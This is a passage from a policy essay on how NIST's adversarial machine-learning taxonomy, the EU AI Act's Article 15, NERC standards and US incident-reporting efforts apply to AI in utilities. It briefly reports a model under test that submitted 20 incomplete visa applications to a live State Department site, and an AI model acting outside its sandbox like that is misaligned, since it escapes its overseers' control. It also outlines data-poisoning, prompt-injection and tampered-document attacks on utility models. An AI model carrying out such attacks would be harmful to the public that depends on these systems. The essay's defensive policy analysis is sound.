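Lawmakers can also tell regulators to take NIST's work into account. Under a 2021 US law, when the health department sets a penalty for a healthcare organisation, it must consider whether the organisation had followed recognised security practices, which can include NIST's, for the previous 12 months. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's AI RMF profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. The law mostly concerns intentional misuse, such as building AI to encourage self-harm, so it would rarely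 matter for a pump detector.

Courts can use a voluntary document as evidence of what a careful organisation would have known or done. In 2015, a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursue the hotel company Wyndham over poor data security. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what the law required, but the court pointed out that an FTC guide had advised against many of the practices at issue, although the guide didn't say the law required any particular practice.

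Common practice is not always a good defence either. In a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, a court held the owners responsible because the tugs had no working radios to receive a weather warning, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A utility that left its training archive open to every contractor could therefore lose a negligence case even if other utilities did the same. No published decision seems to have used NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy to judge negligence, but an expert witness could point out that NIST had described the attack years earlier.

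### The EU's AI Act

The European Union requires some of these precautions. Annex III of its AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Many models at a utility fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's introductory text lists water pressure monitoring systems as an example of a safety component, but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Suppose a vendor sells the same anomaly detector to one waterworks to prevent burst pipes and to another only to spot intruders. Probably only the first is high-risk, although the same poisoned data could make both miss anomalies.

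An amending law narrowed the category further in July 2026. According to the introductory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation don't count. A demand forecast sold only as a way to save fuel would probably fall outside the category, even on an island where a 90 MW error could cause a blackout. The exclusion gives vendors a reason to describe their products as efficiency tools. But a broad definition would require scheduling software with little effect on safety to go through the same expensive assessment as a pressure monitor.

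The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for systems in the category. The article names several kinds of attack that technical solutions must address "where appropriate". This table compares them with NIST's 2025 edition, though the matches are approximate.

| Article 15 | Closest NIST numbers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .012, .013, .023, .024 | NIST separates attacks by goal and method |
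| Model poisoning | .011, .026, .051 | The Act refers to pre-trained components used in training; NIST also covers changes to the finished model |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | .022, .025 | NIST gives black-box evasion its own number |
| Confidentiality attacks | .031 to .036, .038 | The Act doesn't separate copying a model from learning about its data |
| Model flaws | None, unless an attacker exploits them | NIST leaves out failures without an attacker |
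| Prompt injection, not named | .015, .018 | It might count as an input designed to cause a mistake |
| Energy-latency attacks, not named | .014 | Only the Act's general wording could cover them |

Article 15 also requires resilience against any attempt by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, so the gaps in the list matter less than they seem to. This general duty should cover most prompt injection. It less clearly covers the contractor with legitimate access to the historian, because lawyers could dispute whether the contractor was unauthorised, but the specific reference to data poisoning would still apply.

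Article 15 also covers some failures that NIST's taxonomy leaves out. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether or not anyone caused them deliberately. That would include drift, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats as a robustness problem. Systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that retrains only on readings it didn't flag arguably creates such a loop, and Kravchik and colleagues exploited this kind of retraining to poison detectors.

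It is harder to know how much protection is enough, because Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level and gives no number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies several legal challenges in these provisions. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. A manufacturer can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the separate Cyber Resilience Act, to the extent that its formal declaration covers them.

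Late standards were one reason for postponing the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists critical infrastructure among the areas affected. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

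A model built into a regulated product can have a different deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, which could include a safety component inside pressure equipment. A system on the market before its deadline generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, so in plants that keep equipment for 10 to 15 years, some models could stay outside the rules into the 2040s.

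Most duties fall on the provider, usually the vendor, which helps small utilities because the vendor does the testing once for all its customers. A utility that builds its own model becomes the provider and has to do this work itself. A utility that uses a high-risk system has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

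### The 15-minute test for US electricity

American utilities have no equivalent of Article 15. Their binding duties come from rules for each sector, and those for electricity are among the most detailed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the bulk power system, which consists mainly of large power stations and high-voltage lines. The standards become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. They mostly exclude local distribution, so they usually wouldn't cover the local grids targeted by the GridTroj backdoor.

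As of 2025, the requirements in NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards did not mention AI. The standards apply to equipment based mainly on whether its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. Equipment with more potential impact must meet stricter requirements.

A model that sends commands to a large power station would probably pass this test, and the computer running it would come under CIP. A forecast of tomorrow's demand probably wouldn't pass, because planners act on it hours later, and a maintenance assistant on the business network almost certainly wouldn't. A detector that monitors a control network for intruders could come under CIP through a separate category for systems that monitor access. The 15-minute rule focuses on equipment that can cause immediate harm, so it leaves out models that cause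 harm slowly, such as one that delays bearing inspections for two years.

When a model's computer does come under CIP, several requirements help against the attacks in NIST's taxonomy without naming them. For their more important systems, operators have to control who has access, verify the source and integrity of new software, and authorise changes to a recorded baseline. That baseline covers operating systems, installed software, open network ports and security patches, but not training data or a model's parameters. An auditor might treat a new model file as software, but the contractor's false labels in the historian could leave the baseline unchanged.

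Operators also have to check for new security patches at least every 35 days, then install them or plan another way to reduce the risk. This works for flaws that a vendor can patch, but a newly published evasion attack usually comes with no patch, so this rule wouldn't require operators to respond to it.

Water utilities have much lighter obligations. A 2018 law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to computers and automated equipment, and to certify every five years that they have done so. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations challenged the rule, a court suspended it, and the agency withdrew it that October.

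### The 2024 guidelines and a critical audit

The federal government came close to making AI guidance for infrastructure compulsory. An October 2023 executive order directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to apply the AI RMF to critical infrastructure, and DHS published the resulting guidelines in April 2024. They divide the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design or implementation, and arrange their advice under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks on AI systems.

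The order also told officials to begin making suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory within 240 days, by late December 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the guidelines never became binding. But a White House memo of April 2025 did require agencies that run infrastructure themselves to test and monitor "high-impact" AI. It presumed that AI was high-impact if it served safety-critical functions in places such as dams and power grids.

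The 2023 order had separately required the federal agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess its AI risks every year, starting within 90 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the first set in December 2024. All the assessments identified uses of AI, but none fully covered the six activities that GAO considers fundamental to assessing risk. Most didn't fully identify the risks, and none measured risk by combining the probability of an event with the harm it would cause. The agencies therefore couldn't fully match their planned protections to the level of risk.

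This is the definition of risk in the AI RMF, so the agencies had missed its central idea. They blamed the short deadline, among other things, and GAO also faulted DHS's instructions. An improved template in August 2024 still omitted the likelihood of each risk, among other things. DHS agreed to fix the gaps, but the order requiring the annual assessments was revoked a month after GAO's report. The episode also shows that a mandate does not guarantee complete assessments, since every agency submitted one as required and none was complete.

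### Reporting incidents

Pressure for binding rules has since shifted towards incident disclosure, mostly by AI developers. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and a few days later it put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

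The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary incident practices, including notifying the government. Companies therefore heard within about a week that disclosure was both compulsory and good practice. Besides developers, the practices may apply to organisations that deploy advanced agents, but they are not mainly meant for a utility with an ordinary pump detector.

NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents was broader. In the invitation, NIST linked the subject to AI's growing role in critical infrastructure. Its slides, *AI Incident Management*, proposed one line of work to update existing cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and another to address misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. The resulting report, IR 8621, identifies gaps in preparedness and response. NIST says future work includes updating its main incident-response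 guide, SP 800-61, helping developers prepare, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

The last of these matters most to a small utility. Suppose the tampered vendor bulletin makes the utility's maintenance assistant skip a bearing inspection. The pump's manufacturer published the bulletin, a software company built the assistant, a third company trained the language model, and the utility approved the work order. Each of the four holds part of the evidence. Until someone settles each company's duties, the utility would be wise to write them into its contracts, including how long each company keeps its logs.

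### Who actually uses them

No published survey seems to count the utilities that use either NIST document. The nearest evidence is about whether people who build and secure AI know about adversarial attacks. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference and a university alumni network. They also asked 15 students for their views before and after giving them two security puzzles.

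Five of the 12 professionals had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project. About two-thirds thought adding security would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. Seven kept up with new threats, mostly through social media and other online sources. Eight had worked with neural networks. Of those eight, five considered poisoning the most likely attack on a neural network, two chose altered inputs, and one chose reverse engineering.

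Kakkad and colleagues report that people with a background in cybersecurity worried more about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The evidence for this is weak. As printed, the survey item behind the result is about whether machine learning "is essential in today's computer ecosystem", not about worry. They also made six comparisons with only 12 people, and after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, only the link with education in privacy remains significant.

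In the first puzzle, 12 of the 15 students succeeded in training a small text classifier to give high-confidence answers. In the second, they had 15 minutes to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would confuse one kind of cookie with another product, and none managed it. Afterwards, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security. The title describes the study as a comparison of industry and academia, but the two groups answered different questions, so it can't really show how their views differ. The study also didn't involve infrastructure.

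The paper cites larger studies with similar findings on awareness. In one, researchers interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Another, with 72 participants, found that people who build the models had little awareness of security and privacy threats.

The 2026 paper's summary of attacks relies partly on NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy, which NIST had replaced three years earlier. One paper is limited evidence, but if security researchers are still citing the old draft, utilities may well be using old editions too. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that people at a NIST workshop wanted a consistent AI taxonomy and more specific guidance. These people were interested enough to attend, so the average utility is probably less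 familiar with the documents than they are.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, argues that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that they have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper argues that the stakes are higher now. A faulty model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

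AI also depends on the infrastructure that uses it, since data centres need electricity, water and communications. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be there to step in when it fails. Pendleton and colleagues therefore want protections now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

Lee (2026) agrees about the pace, writing in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring its effects on their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring. The argument about cost is strong whatever the exact pace, because a plant may have to keep a poor design for 15 years. The internet comparison is less useful for deciding what to require, since many of the resulting break-ins exploited ordinary weaknesses such as default passwords.

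The main argument for binding rules is that a utility saves money by skipping a test, while its customers bear much of the harm. Voluntary advice also tends to reach organisations that were already careful. Agencies had warned for years about the exposed devices and missing passwords behind the recent attacks on US water systems. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. Stronger basic cybersecurity is one of its three main areas.

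Supporters of voluntary guidance reply that attacks change faster than laws. NIST can revise its taxonomy in a year or two, but the list of attacks in Article 15 of the EU AI Act dates from 2024 and doesn't name prompt injection. The EU also had to postpone its rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. A detailed mandate may also lead companies to spend money proving compliance with an outdated list instead of fixing their own worst weakness.

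Cost is the most serious objection for small utilities. Suppose an annual evaluation of a model costs $60,000. A utility with 300,000 customers would pay 20 cents per customer, and one with 1,500 would pay $40. The small utility might drop a useful leak detector to avoid the expense, or pay for the evaluation with money meant for replacing pipes. The Technology Policy Institute similarly says that compliance costs weigh more on smaller AI developers, though it doesn't consider this a major problem in that market at present. Participants at an earlier NIST workshop asked for guidance that suits organisations of different sizes and for less overlap between frameworks.

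The two sides disagree less if the rules separate results from methods. A law could require every water utility to have a working high-level switch that no one can reach from the network, and require vendors to test their models against attacks. The statute would not need to list attacks by number for either requirement, and one vendor could do the expensive testing for hundreds of customers. NIST's taxonomy could stay voluntary, as a regularly updated guide to which attacks vendors should test. Small utilities would still need money and technical help to install and check the switch.
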